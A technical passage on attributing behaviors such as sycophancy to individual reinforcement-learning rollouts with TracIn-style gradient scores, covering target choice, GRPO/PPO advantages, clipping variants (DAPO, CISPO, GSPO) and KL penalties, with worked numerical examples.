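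The tokens in a rollout have gradients of different sizes. The derivative of a sampled token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability, so it is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.8 for one with a probability of 0.2. Most of a response's gradient may therefore come from a few uncertain choices.

Token scores are most useful when a behavior occupies a small part of a long response. If only 3 of 300 tokens carry the behavior, the other 297 can easily outweigh them in the average. This seems to have happened with Nautiyal's planted nonsense word. The gradient of the word alone pointed toward a suitable target on all three random seeds, but the gradient of the whole response did not reliably do so. However, the word was a single token, and a habit like flattery may be spread across many.

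Whole rollouts are the natural unit for most purposes. The reward belongs to the complete response, a person can read the response and judge whether its score makes sense, and an engineer can remove it from the buffer. Under GRPO, however, removing one response changes the gradients of all the others in its group, because every advantage depends on the whole group's rewards. Shu and colleagues chose PPO partly for this reason. In a group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages before any rescaling are 0.75 for the rewarded response and $-0.25$ for each of the others. Removing the rewarded response leaves the other three with advantages of zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

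This is a good reason not to treat a GRPO rollout's score as a forecast of what removing the rollout would do. The score is still valid as a share of the update that took place, because the advantages were fixed numbers by then. PPO can have the same problem. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that implementations often normalize advantages across a batch, and they treat the normalized values as constants.

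Scoring the group as a whole avoids this problem, because removing a group from the batch doesn't change any other group's advantages. The advantages within a group add up to zero, so subtracting the group's average dot product from each response's dot product doesn't change the group's total score. This means the total is large and positive only when the responses with higher rewards also had gradients that pointed more toward the target. If all the responses resemble the behavior equally, their scores cancel, even if the resemblance is strong.

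Scoring whole training steps takes the least computation. The score of a step is $\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)$, which needs two sets of saved parameters and no gradients for individual rollouts. It includes the effects of the optimizer, clipping and penalties on the update, and one can check it directly by evaluating the target before and after the step. But it gives every rollout in the step the same value. Nautiyal points out that no method can separate rollouts that share one gradient record, so step scores can at best show when a behavior was learned. One could use them to find the steps where the target rose most, then compute separate gradients only for the rollouts in those steps.

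## Choosing a target that represents the behavior

Every dot product in a TracIn score uses the target's gradient, so the target must be a differentiable function of the model's parameters. But a disposition such as flattery is a tendency across many prompts and sampled responses. Researchers usually measure it by sampling responses, judging each one and counting those that show it. That count has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the parameters leaves most sampled texts unchanged and occasionally switches one to a different text, so the count stays flat and then jumps. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* when they traced a language model's grammar to its training sentences, because accuracy on their test pairs had either a zero gradient or a discontinuity.

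The probabilities that a model assigns to texts do vary smoothly, so most targets use those.

### One response

The simplest target is the log-probability of one action in one state. Hu and colleagues write it as

$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta)=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

and use it for behaviors like slowing down behind another car in a driving simulator. The scores then show which training records made that action more likely in that situation. For a language model, the action is a whole response $y^*$ to a prompt $x^*$. Its log-probability is a sum over tokens, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out:

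$$f(\theta)=\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x^*)=\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x^*,y^*_{<t}).$$

A single example works as the target in a simulator with five possible actions, where one action can be the whole behavior, but a language model can flatter in many wordings. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that no single example can capture a behavior like sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and that using one as the target biases the scores toward training examples with similar wording.

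### The frequency of a behavior

The frequency of a behavior has a gradient even though the sampled count does not. Let $b(x,y)$ be 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. Over a set of test prompts, the expected frequency is

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,b(x,y).$$

Changing the parameters changes only the probabilities in this sum. The verdict on any given text stays the same. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$,

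$$\nabla F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,b(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x,y)\,g(x,y)\big],$$

where $g$ is the plain gradient. So the gradient of the frequency is the average plain gradient over the model's own outputs, weighted by whether the behavior appears. This is the policy gradient with $b$ in place of the reward. Like a reward, $b$ doesn't have to be differentiable, so the verdicts can come from a person, a rule or another model. *Learning to Present* (2026) uses both rules and model judges to reward a model for making slides.

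Plain gradients average to zero over the policy's own outputs, which allows a second form:

$$\nabla F=F(1-F)\,\big(\bar g_{\text{with}}-\bar g_{\text{without}}\big).$$

Here $\bar g_{\text{with}}$ is the average plain gradient of the responses that show the behavior, and $\bar g_{\text{without}}$ is the average for the rest. Anything that differs on average between the two groups can therefore enter the target.

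The three-answer policy from the previous section, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, shows how much narrower a single response is than a behavior. Suppose answers two and three flatter the user in different words, and answer one does not. The frequency of flattery is 0.5, and its gradient with respect to the logits is $(-0.25,\,0.15,\,0.10)$. The table gives the dot product for a rollout with an advantage of 1.

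| Rewarded answer | Target: log-probability of answer three | Target: frequency of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| One (no flattery) | −0.32 | −0.19 |
| Two (flattery) | −0.12 | 0.21 |
| Three (flattery) | 0.98 | 0.16 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, rewarding answer two raises the frequency of flattery from 0.5 to 0.521 but lowers the probability of answer three from 0.2 to 0.197. An investigator who took answer three as the target would conclude that this rollout had reduced flattery. The conflict should be milder in a language model, where similar wordings share weights, but it won't disappear.

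The gradient of the frequency target has to be estimated from sampled responses. If a behavior appears in 1% of responses, a thousand samples contain about ten examples of it, and the estimate depends heavily on those ten. If the behavior never appears in the samples, the estimated gradient is zero. A hand-written example avoids this problem because its log-probability can always be differentiated.

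### Expected return

With the reward in place of $b$, the frequency becomes the expected return. Hu and colleagues wanted a target for it but saw two obstacles to using it directly. The outputs to average over change with the policy, so there is no fixed validation set, and raw returns are very noisy. They therefore freeze a reference policy $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ and its advantage estimates $\hat A^{\text{ref}}$:

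$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi^{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat A^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big].$$

This target rises when better-than-average actions become more likely and worse-than-average actions become less likely. *CUPID* (2025) uses a similar approach for robots, tracing a policy's performance to its training data through the log-likelihoods of actions in the policy's own rollouts.

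For language models, Hu and colleagues use whole responses:

$$f^{\text{seq}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi^{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\hat A^{\text{ref}}_{-1}(x,y)\big].$$

The subscript $-1$ marks the advantage estimate at the last token. In their setup, a reward model scores the finished response, while a KL penalty applies at every token. Using the last token's advantage emphasizes the reward model's score. In their filtering experiment on toxic text, $f^{\text{seq}}$ clearly outperformed $f^{\text{return}}$.

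Return targets identify the rollouts that helped the policy earn more reward, which may not be the ones that taught a particular habit. In OpenAI's goblin case, a rollout that earned the Nerdy reward with a good joke could score as high as one that mentioned a goblin.

The choice of target can also be somewhat circular. Hu and colleagues take the policy at the start of each round as the reference, so the rollout buffer doubles as the validation set and the method needs no extra sampling. But then the advantages under examination also define the standard for judging them. Hu and colleagues respond that errors in individual advantages largely cancel out in the aggregate. That seems right for independent errors, but not if the reward model consistently overrates flattery, because more flattery will then count as an improvement under the target.

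### Reference answers

Shu and colleagues avoid this circularity by taking their standard from outside the policy. Their target is the supervised loss on a validation set of human-preferred answers, each with its reasoning and final result:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{val}}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{val}}}-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The target examples come from a dataset's official validation split where one exists, and otherwise from a random held-out 10% of the training data. Only the answer's tokens count toward the loss, not the prompt's. The resulting scores show which rollouts pushed the model toward similar answers.

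The method also applies to unwanted behavior if one collects examples of that behavior instead of good answers. It is then closely related to the frequency target, because dividing $\nabla F$ by $F$ gives $\nabla\log F=\bar g_{\text{with}}$, the average gradient that supervised training would follow on the model's own examples of the behavior. With human-written examples, the average is instead over texts the policy might never produce, and the gradient reflects their style as well as their content.

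Shu and colleagues found that rollouts with positive scores tended to contain explicit step-by-step arithmetic and clear algebra, while those with negative scores tended toward shortcuts and inconsistent logic. They interpret this as evidence that the scores track the quality of reasoning. That may be right, but reference answers that spell out their steps would also raise the scores of rollouts with the same layout.

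### Contrasting two texts

One can remove much of the shared style by subtracting it. Take a response $y^+$ that shows the behavior and a response $y^-$ that is otherwise as similar as possible:

$$f(\theta)=\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x).$$

The gradient is the difference between the two texts' plain gradients, so any part they share cancels. The scores show which rollouts shifted the model's preference from the second text toward the first.

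Nautiyal builds such a pair for the planted nonsense word from a written sentence that contains it and the same sentence with a neutral word in its place. The subtraction is meant to cancel fluency, or how natural the text is to the model overall. Nautiyal also tries two targets without a contrast: the word placed at the start of a reply, and the word's own tokens wherever they occur in real responses. The first of these sometimes pointed in the wrong direction because the surrounding context mattered so much.

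The target doesn't always need to contrast a correct sentence with an incorrect one. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical construction or fact, then checked whether attribution methods could find those sentences. For facts and for two of the four constructions, ranking by influence on the correct sentence gave similar results to ranking by influence on the contrast. For reflexives such as "himself" and for words like "anymore" that need a negative context, the correct sentence alone was not enough. Using the contrast didn't guarantee success either. On the largest training set, at most 30% of the ten top-ranked sentences for reflexives contained the construction, compared with up to 86% for the easiest construction.

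One pair is still a narrow target, so Dai and colleagues average over hundreds of pairs. Their loss for each pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the pair's difference in log-probability and $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. Each pair's gradient is therefore weighted by $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.05 for a pair the model gets right by a margin of 3 and 0.73 for one it gets wrong by a margin of 1. This concentrates the target on preferences that are still weak. They then retrained without the 60,000 most influential sentences that lacked the construction itself. For all 15 grammatical phenomena, accuracy on separate test pairs fell further than after removing similar random sentences, by a median of about 12 percentage points. The result supports using averaged contrasts to represent a general ability, although the test used supervised training and influence functions rather than TracIn.

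Kowal and colleagues base their target on the model's internal activations instead of its output text. The target is $f(\theta)=v\cdot a_\ell(x;\theta)$, where $a_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ on a test input $x$ and $v$ is a direction in activation space that researchers have associated with a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy. In their main supervised fine-tuning test, removing the data ranked highest with this target reduced the trait more than removing the data ranked highest by ordinary influence functions did, on all four datasets. But in a long reinforcement learning run, a direction found at one checkpoint may not represent the same trait at another.

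### Fixed and rebuilt targets

Scores from different rounds can be added together only if the target stays the same for the whole run. A target made of fixed texts can do this, but the wording of a behavior can change during training, and fixed texts won't reflect the change.

The frequency $F$ is also the same function throughout training, but estimating its gradient requires new samples at every checkpoint. Reusing the first batch, with its verdicts and baseline, saves effort but freezes the target. In the three-answer policy, the frozen target's gradient stays at $(-0.25,\,0.15,\,0.10)$ however far training proceeds. If the policy reaches probabilities of 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40, flattery is already at 95% and has little room to grow. The gradient from rewarding answer two at that point has a dot product of 0.007 with the true gradient of $F$ and 0.040 with the frozen one, so the frozen samples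 exaggerate the late rollout's contribution about sixfold.

Liu and colleagues prove that, for return as well, the surrogate's gradient equals the gradient of expected return at the reference policy when the advantages are exact. This gives an exception to the rule that Hu and colleagues' return scores can't be added across rounds. If one takes every dot product at the start of its round and the advantages are accurate, the scores add up to approximately the change in expected return.

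The remaining choice is which policy supplies the samples. The current policy is the natural source for finding what changed the behavior's frequency at that moment, but early in a run it may produce no examples. The final policy produces plenty, and a target made from them shows which rollouts moved the model toward the behavior as it appears at the end of training. But an early policy may assign these samples very low probability for reasons unrelated to the behavior, such as a format the model learned later. Pairing each sample with a final-policy response that lacks the behavior but answers the same prompt would cancel some of this effect.

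Liu and colleagues use the final policy of each training window as the reference because they want to explain where training ended up. On two simulated-robot tasks, filtering with this reference led to higher returns than filtering with the window's starting policy or with a pool of all the window's rollouts. This is evidence about selecting data to increase reward, and it may not extend to tracing a habit.

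### From a behavioral test to a target gradient

Suppose a model has started agreeing with users who are wrong. Counting how often it agrees is not enough to test for this, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which examines sycophancy in human preference data, grades responses according to whether the user's claim is valid. Raters' strongest preferences for validating responses were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. So each test prompt should contain a false claim, and $b$ should be 1 only if the response endorses it.

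With 100 such prompts and eight sampled responses to each, suppose that 240 of the 800 responses endorse the claim, a frequency of 0.30. The estimated target gradient is

$$\hat g_F=\frac{1}{800}\sum_{x}\sum_{j=1}^{8}\big(b_{xj}-\bar b_x\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{xj}\mid x),$$

where $\bar b_x$ is the share of endorsements among the eight responses to prompt $x$. If six of the eight endorse the claim, each of those six has a weight of 0.25 and each of the other two has $-0.75$. Subtracting a separate baseline for each prompt means that the estimate compares responses to the same question, which limits the noise from differences in topic. (Including a response in its own baseline shrinks the expected gradient by an eighth but leaves the expected direction unchanged.)

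The log-probability here must be summed over tokens, even if the training loss averages them, because the behavior's frequency depends on the probabilities of whole responses. *GradAlign* (2026), a method for selecting training problems, builds a similar target from fresh rollouts on validation problems, with correctness as the binary reward. It samples more rollouts for each validation problem than for each training candidate because the target needs a more precise estimate. It also normalizes the advantages as GRPO does. Doing so here would change the relative weight of the prompts, and the result would no longer be the gradient of the overall frequency.

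Such a target can easily represent tone more than the behavior itself. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) describes responses written at seven levels of sycophancy and rated by a model from 0 to 4 on separate attributes. Overt flattery, over-eagerness and positive sentiment rose by about 0.83 points per level, while conformity to the user's beliefs rose by only 0.15. A target that contrasted the top of this scale with the bottom would mostly represent gushing, and could miss a rollout that taught the model to endorse errors in a neutral tone.

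Response length can also affect the target. Suppose 80% of the endorsing responses are long, compared with 30% of the others, and that a plain gradient is the sum of a part $u$ for endorsing and a part $v$ for being long. The difference between the group averages is then $u+0.5v$, so a rewarded rollout that is long and politely corrects the user gets credit through $v$. This credit is valid for forecasting, because making long responses more likely also makes endorsement more common as long as the two are correlated. But it would mislead someone looking for the rollouts that taught the model to agree. Comparing only responses of similar length removes the $v$ term.

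The influence of topic is harder to remove with hand-written examples. When Sindlinger and colleagues looked for the training sentences behind facts such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top-ranked sentences in one test mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. A target made from a few flattering replies about poetry could similarly favor rollouts about poetry. It helps to spread the prompts over many subjects and to edit each response so that only its verdict on the claim changes, although a clumsy edit can make the two versions differ in fluency too.

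One can test a candidate target before scoring any rollouts with it by moving the parameters a small distance along its gradient, sampling responses to prompts that weren't used to build it, and measuring endorsement of false claims, length and praise separately. If the responses get longer and contain more praise but don't endorse false claims more often, the target represents the wrong behavior.

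## How clipping and KL penalties change the scores

The basic score assumes that each update multiplies a rollout's plain gradient by its advantage. In PPO and GRPO, this is exact only while the policy is still the one that sampled the rollouts. After the first update, the training objective gives each token its own multiplier, which is sometimes zero. A KL penalty may add another multiplier that doesn't depend on the reward.

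### The clipped objective

The *probability ratio* keeps track of how far the policy has moved since it sampled the rollouts. For token $\tau$ of a response sampled at the start of round $k$, it is

$$r_\tau(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_\tau\mid x,y_{<\tau})}{\pi_{\theta^{(k)}}(y_\tau\mid x,y_{<\tau})}.$$

For each token or action, Schulman and colleagues maximize

$$L_\tau(\theta)=\min\big(r_\tau A,\ \text{clip}(r_\tau,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

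The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Since $\nabla r_\tau=r_\tau\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the first product has the gradient $r_\tau A\,g_\tau$, where $g_\tau$ is the token's plain gradient. Outside the clip range the second product is a constant, with a gradient of zero. The minimum selects between them according to the sign of the advantage, so the gradient of $L_\tau$ is $w(r_\tau,A)\,g_\tau$, with

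$$w(r,A)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A>0 \text{ and } r>1+\epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{if } A<0 \text{ and } r<1-\epsilon,\\ rA & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$ and an advantage of 1, a ratio of 1.1 gives a weight of 1.1, and a ratio of 1.3 gives zero. At 1.3, the token is already 30% more likely than when the policy sampled it, and raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective. With an advantage of $-1$, a ratio of 0.7 gives zero for the same reason. But a ratio of 1.3 gives $-1.3$, because the token has become more likely and the objective still favors lowering its probability. Clipping therefore applies only to tokens whose probability has already moved in the direction their advantage favors.

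The score of a GRPO rollout with $T_i$ tokens becomes

$$S_i(f)=\sum_{t:\,i\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T_i}w\big(r_{i,\tau}(\theta_t),A_i\big)\;g_{i,\tau}(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla f(\theta_t).$$

The advantage is no longer a common factor, so one can't compute a single dot product for the rollout and multiply it by the advantage afterward unless every ratio is 1.

### When clipping is active

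At the first update of a round, every ratio is exactly 1, which is inside the clip range, so the weight is just the advantage. *LeanGRPO* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to speed up the training of image and video generators. It shows that with one update per batch, and the same software for sampling and training, the clipped loss has the same gradient as the plain policy-gradient loss. The code can then keep the gradients from the sampling stage instead of recomputing them.

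How much of a run trains at a ratio of 1 depends on the training recipe. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, describes a run with a single update after each sampling stage, so clipping never had any effect. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source system for training reasoning models, splits each batch of 8,192 responses into 16 updates of 512. The policy changes with each update, so only the responses in the first update, one in sixteen, train at a ratio of 1.

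This example of clipping uses the three-answer policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The buffer contains only answer three, with an advantage of 1, and training makes four passes over it at a learning rate of 0.1. The target is the log-probability of answer three.

| Pass | Ratio before the update | Weight | Score from this pass | Score with the ratio set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
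| 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.102 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.087 |
| Total | | | 0.200 | 0.366 |

The target actually rises by 0.198, so the score with the correct weights is about 1% too high. The last column shows the result of treating the parameters loaded from each pass as the policy that sampled the rollout. This mistake is easy to make because much training code computes the old log-probabilities from whatever model it has loaded. With this mistake, the ratio is always 1, so nothing is clipped, and the total is almost twice the true change.

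Hu and colleagues avoid the problem in their step-by-step version by storing each action's log-probability at sampling time in their buffer and differentiating the clipped objective at each update's parameters. Their other version uses less compute because it takes a single dot product at the start of the round, but it can't account for clipping because every ratio is 1 at that point. The scores that Shu and colleagues use to filter responses have the same limitation. Their formula includes the clipped loss, but they evaluate it before the update, so a response can pass the filter and then lose part of its effect to clipping.

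Hidden clipping matters more because it affects some tokens more than others. *DAPO* reports that tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a large reasoning model, found that words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of direction in the model's reasoning, were rare in the base model. Their ratios rose sharply at the first update, and clipping then removed them from later ones. A new behavior is likely to depend on such improbable tokens, so scores that don't account for clipping will tend to overstate how much the rollouts that display it contributed to later updates.

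### Stored probabilities at a distant checkpoint

Storing the sampling probabilities solves this problem only if one evaluates the gradient near the update that used the rollout. Suppose an investigator has the stored values but only a late checkpoint, where the three answers have probabilities of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.92. The ratios are now 0.1, 0.1 and 4.6. A rollout rewarded for answer three has zero weight because its ratio is far above 1.2, and a rollout punished for answer one has zero weight because its ratio is far below 0.8. Both rollouts trained the policy to choose answer three, but neither gets any credit when the gradient is evaluated at the late checkpoint.

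The rollouts that still have weight are mostly those whose probabilities didn't move in the direction training pushed them. If a faulty grader had once given answer three an advantage of $-1$, that rollout would have a weight of $-4.6$ and could dominate the ranking. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states that, in general, a token's weight can't exceed $1+\epsilon$ when its advantage is 1 but has no lower bound when its advantage is $-1$. A token that went from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5 despite an advantage of $-1$ would have a weight of $-500$.

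If only distant checkpoints exist, it is better to leave out the ratio and use the advantage alone. The resulting score describes a hypothetical update at the checkpoint used, as in the all-checkpoints sum discussed earlier, but it doesn't systematically exclude the rollouts that had a lasting effect.

The most reliable solution is to save the weight of every token during training, which takes one number per token per update, because recomputing the ratios later can give different values even with the right parameters. Zheng and colleagues note that fast sampling software and training software assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. In one 48-layer model, about 10% of the subnetworks chosen for the same response changed after each update, which made the token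 ratios fluctuate widely. Zheng and colleagues had earlier stabilized GRPO on such models by recording the sampling policy's choices and reusing them when computing the ratios. Attribution code for such a run would also need to reuse the recorded choices.

### Asymmetric limits and clipped weights

Several newer algorithms change when, or whether, a token's weight drops to zero. *DAPO* raises the upper limit on the ratio from the usual 1.2 to 1.28, which gives rare tokens more room. Under the usual limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops it, while a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. *DAPO* keeps the lower limit at 0.8 because a looser one would let training push some tokens' probabilities to zero. The change affects the scores only through tokens with a positive advantage and a ratio between 1.2 and 1.28, which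 would have zero weight under the usual limit but keep their full weight under *DAPO*.

The algorithm in *MiniMax-M1*, called CISPO, never drops a token because of its ratio. It puts the limit on the weight instead of on the objective:

$$\nabla L_\tau^{\text{CISPO}}=\text{clip}\big(r_\tau,\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}\big)\,A\,g_\tau.$$

The code treats the clipped ratio as a constant when differentiating, so a ratio above the limit gives a capped weight rather than zero. In practice, the MiniMax team set only an upper limit. The table compares the token weights, with CISPO's limit set to 1.2 for illustration.

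| Advantage | Ratio | PPO, 0.8 to 1.2 | DAPO, 0.8 to 1.28 | CISPO, cap of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 |

The same buffer, with the same advantages, can therefore produce different scores under each algorithm. A rollout full of rare but rewarded words might have nearly all its influence at one update under PPO but spread it over many under CISPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes CISPO's cap as trading some bias for lower variance. That bias is not a problem for attribution, because the score describes the update that training made, even if that update was biased.

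DAPO and CISPO also divide by the total number of tokens in a group, whereas GRPO averages within each response first. The matching score replaces $1/(bT_i)$ with the reciprocal of the relevant token total, so longer responses count for more.

### One ratio for the whole response

Zheng and colleagues object to token-level ratios altogether. The reward belongs to the whole response, and a ratio based on one sampled token can't properly correct for the difference between two distributions, so they consider it mostly a source of noise. Their algorithm, GSPO, uses a single ratio per response, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

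$$s_i(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta^{(k)}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i}.$$

Without clipping, the gradient is

$$s_i\,A_i\,\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{\tau}g_{i,\tau},$$

so every token in a response has the same weight. This restores the convenient form of the basic score, in which one number multiplies the rollout's average token gradient. Clipping now removes the whole response or none of it.

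The clip range is also far narrower. In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues let $s_i$ fall 0.0003 below 1 or rise 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for the token ratios in their GRPO baseline. A 1,000-token response reaches the upper limit when it becomes about 1.49 times as likely. If one token doubles in probability and the other 999 stay the same, $s_i$ is $2^{1/1000}\approx1.0007$, which is over the limit. Clipping would then reduce a rewarded response's weight to zero, whereas GRPO would drop only the one token.

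Zheng and colleagues measured about a hundred times as many clipped tokens under GSPO as under GRPO, although GSPO trained more efficiently. Many rollouts in a GSPO run therefore have a score of exactly zero at some updates, and a ranking that ignores clipping would wrongly credit them with influence at those updates.

The size of $s_i$ matters much less, since it usually stays very close to 1. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports an experiment that removed this factor from GSPO's gradient but kept the clipping. On a mathematics task with a 30-billion-parameter model, the training curves with and without it mostly overlapped. Similar learning curves don't prove that individual rollouts had similar effects, but multiplying by a number close to 1 changes a rollout's score very little. For GSPO, it is important to know which responses were clipped, but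 setting $s_i$ to 1 for the rest should do little harm.

### KL penalties inside the reward

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Training algorithms use it as a penalty in several ways, and the effect on the scores depends on where they apply the penalty and which policy they compare the current one with.

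In PPO training of language models, the penalty is usually part of the reward. *DeepSeekMath* writes the reward at each token as

$$R_\tau=R^{\text{model}}_\tau-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_\tau\mid x,y_{<\tau})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_\tau\mid x,y_{<\tau})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference policy, usually the model from before reinforcement learning. The algorithm computes this number once, after sampling, and doesn't differentiate it. The penalty therefore changes the advantage but adds no gradient of its own, and the score formula stays the same.

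With a KL penalty, two responses with the same score from the reward model can have different advantages. If $\beta=0.04$, a token with a probability of 0.9 under the policy and 0.3 under the reference loses $0.04\log 3\approx0.044$ of reward, while a token with a probability of 0.1 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference gains about 0.064. PPO's advantages also include later rewards, so penalties later in the response may lower a token's advantage.

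When the KL penalty is part of the reward, its effect on the advantage can be only partly separated from the reward model's. The advantage is a weighted sum of rewards and value estimates, so the penalties' direct contribution to the sum can be identified. The value estimates can't be divided between the two sources, because the critic, the second model that PPO trains, learns to predict the combined reward. A full separation would need separate value estimates for the reward model's scores and the penalties. *DeepSeekMath* moves the penalty out of the reward and gives a simpler advantage calculation as a reason.

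### KL penalties toward the reference policy in the loss

GRPO instead subtracts $\beta$ times an estimate of the divergence directly from the objective. Let $u_\tau$ be the reference probability of the sampled token divided by its probability under the current policy. The usual estimate is

$$\hat D_\tau=u_\tau-\log u_\tau-1,\qquad u_\tau=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_\tau\mid x,y_{<\tau})}{\pi_\theta(y_\tau\mid x,y_{<\tau})}.$$

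Only the denominator of $u_\tau$ depends on the parameters, so $\nabla u_\tau=-u_\tau g_\tau$ and $\nabla\log u_\tau=-g_\tau$. Hence

$$\nabla\hat D_\tau=-u_\tau g_\tau+g_\tau=(1-u_\tau)\,g_\tau.$$

Subtracting $\beta\hat D_\tau$ from the objective therefore adds $\beta(u_\tau-1)\,g_\tau$ to its gradient. At a ratio of 1, where clipping is inactive, the token's total weight is

$$m_\tau=A+\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_\tau\mid x,y_{<\tau})}{\pi_\theta(y_\tau\mid x,y_{<\tau})}-1\right).$$

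*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) derives the GRPO gradient by the same steps. With $\beta=0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the weights are:

| Probability under policy / reference | KL part | Total, advantage 1 | Total, advantage 0 | Total, advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.3 | −0.027 | 0.973 | −0.027 | −1.027 |
| 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.160 | 1.160 | 0.160 | −0.840 |

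The KL penalty makes a token less likely if the policy favors it more than the reference does, and more likely if the policy favors it less. The KL part can't fall below $-\beta$ but has no upper limit. If a token has probability 0.001 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference, its KL part is about 20, far more than a typical advantage. Such tokens are rarely sampled, but a long response is more likely to contain one, and a single one could put the whole response at the top of a ranking.

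*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) identifies these large weights as a cause of noisy updates and unstable training, and corrects for them by multiplying the estimate by the probability ratio. Differentiating the product $r_\tau\hat D_\tau$ gives $-r_\tau\log u_\tau\,g_\tau$, so the KL part of the weight becomes $\beta r_\tau\log u_\tau$. At a ratio of 1, the two tokens in the table have KL parts of $-0.044$ and 0.064, and the extreme token's KL part falls from 20 to 0.25.

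Reconstructing a score requires knowing which KL estimator the training code used and how the code differentiated it, as well as the KL coefficient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares several common estimators. The simplest, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, has the correct average value. But if the training code differentiates it as part of the loss, its gradient is $g_\tau$ for every token, whatever the reference probability. The KL penalty then contributes $-\beta g_\tau$ for every token, which averages to zero over the policy's samples and so doesn't pull the policy toward the reference. The usual GRPO estimator does pull it toward the reference. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same per-token gradient for this estimator and shows that it averages to the gradient of the KL divergence with the two policies in the opposite order.

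The reference can also change during a run. In *DeepSeekMath*'s iterative version of GRPO, the current policy becomes the new reference at the start of each outer iteration. All the KL parts are zero then, and a score computed with the original model as the reference would be wrong. DAPO and CISPO have no KL penalty, so their scores need no KL part.

### KL penalties toward the sampling policy

Schulman and colleagues also proposed a version of PPO without clipping, in which a penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the one that sampled the buffer:

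$$L^{\text{KL}}(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[r(\theta)\,A-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta^{(k)}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\big].$$

At the start of a round, the two policies are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and the penalty has no gradient. The weight is therefore the advantage, as in the clipped version. As the policy moves, the penalty gradually pulls it back, and the reward term keeps its full weight.

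In the three-answer example, after one rewarded update on answer three, the penalty's gradient with respect to the logits is $\beta$ times the difference between the old and new probabilities (old minus new). With $\beta=1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty contributes $-0.0025$ to the target at the second update, compared with 0.102 from the reward term. A score computed only at the start of the round would omit the penalty's contribution.

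Schulman and colleagues adjust $\beta$ after each policy update, halving it when the divergence is well below a chosen level and doubling it when the divergence is well above, so attribution code needs the value of $\beta$ from each round. On their robot tasks, the best penalized version reached an average normalized score of 0.74, against 0.82 for clipping. Liu and colleagues still use the penalized form to test RL-IF, because its theory assumes a smooth loss and the clipped objective has a kink at the edge of the clipping range.

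Some PPO code uses the KL divergence only as a stopping rule. Shu and colleagues describe ending training on a buffer early once the policy has moved too far from the one that collected the data. This rule adds nothing to the gradient, but a TracIn score computed over the planned number of passes will include updates that never took place.

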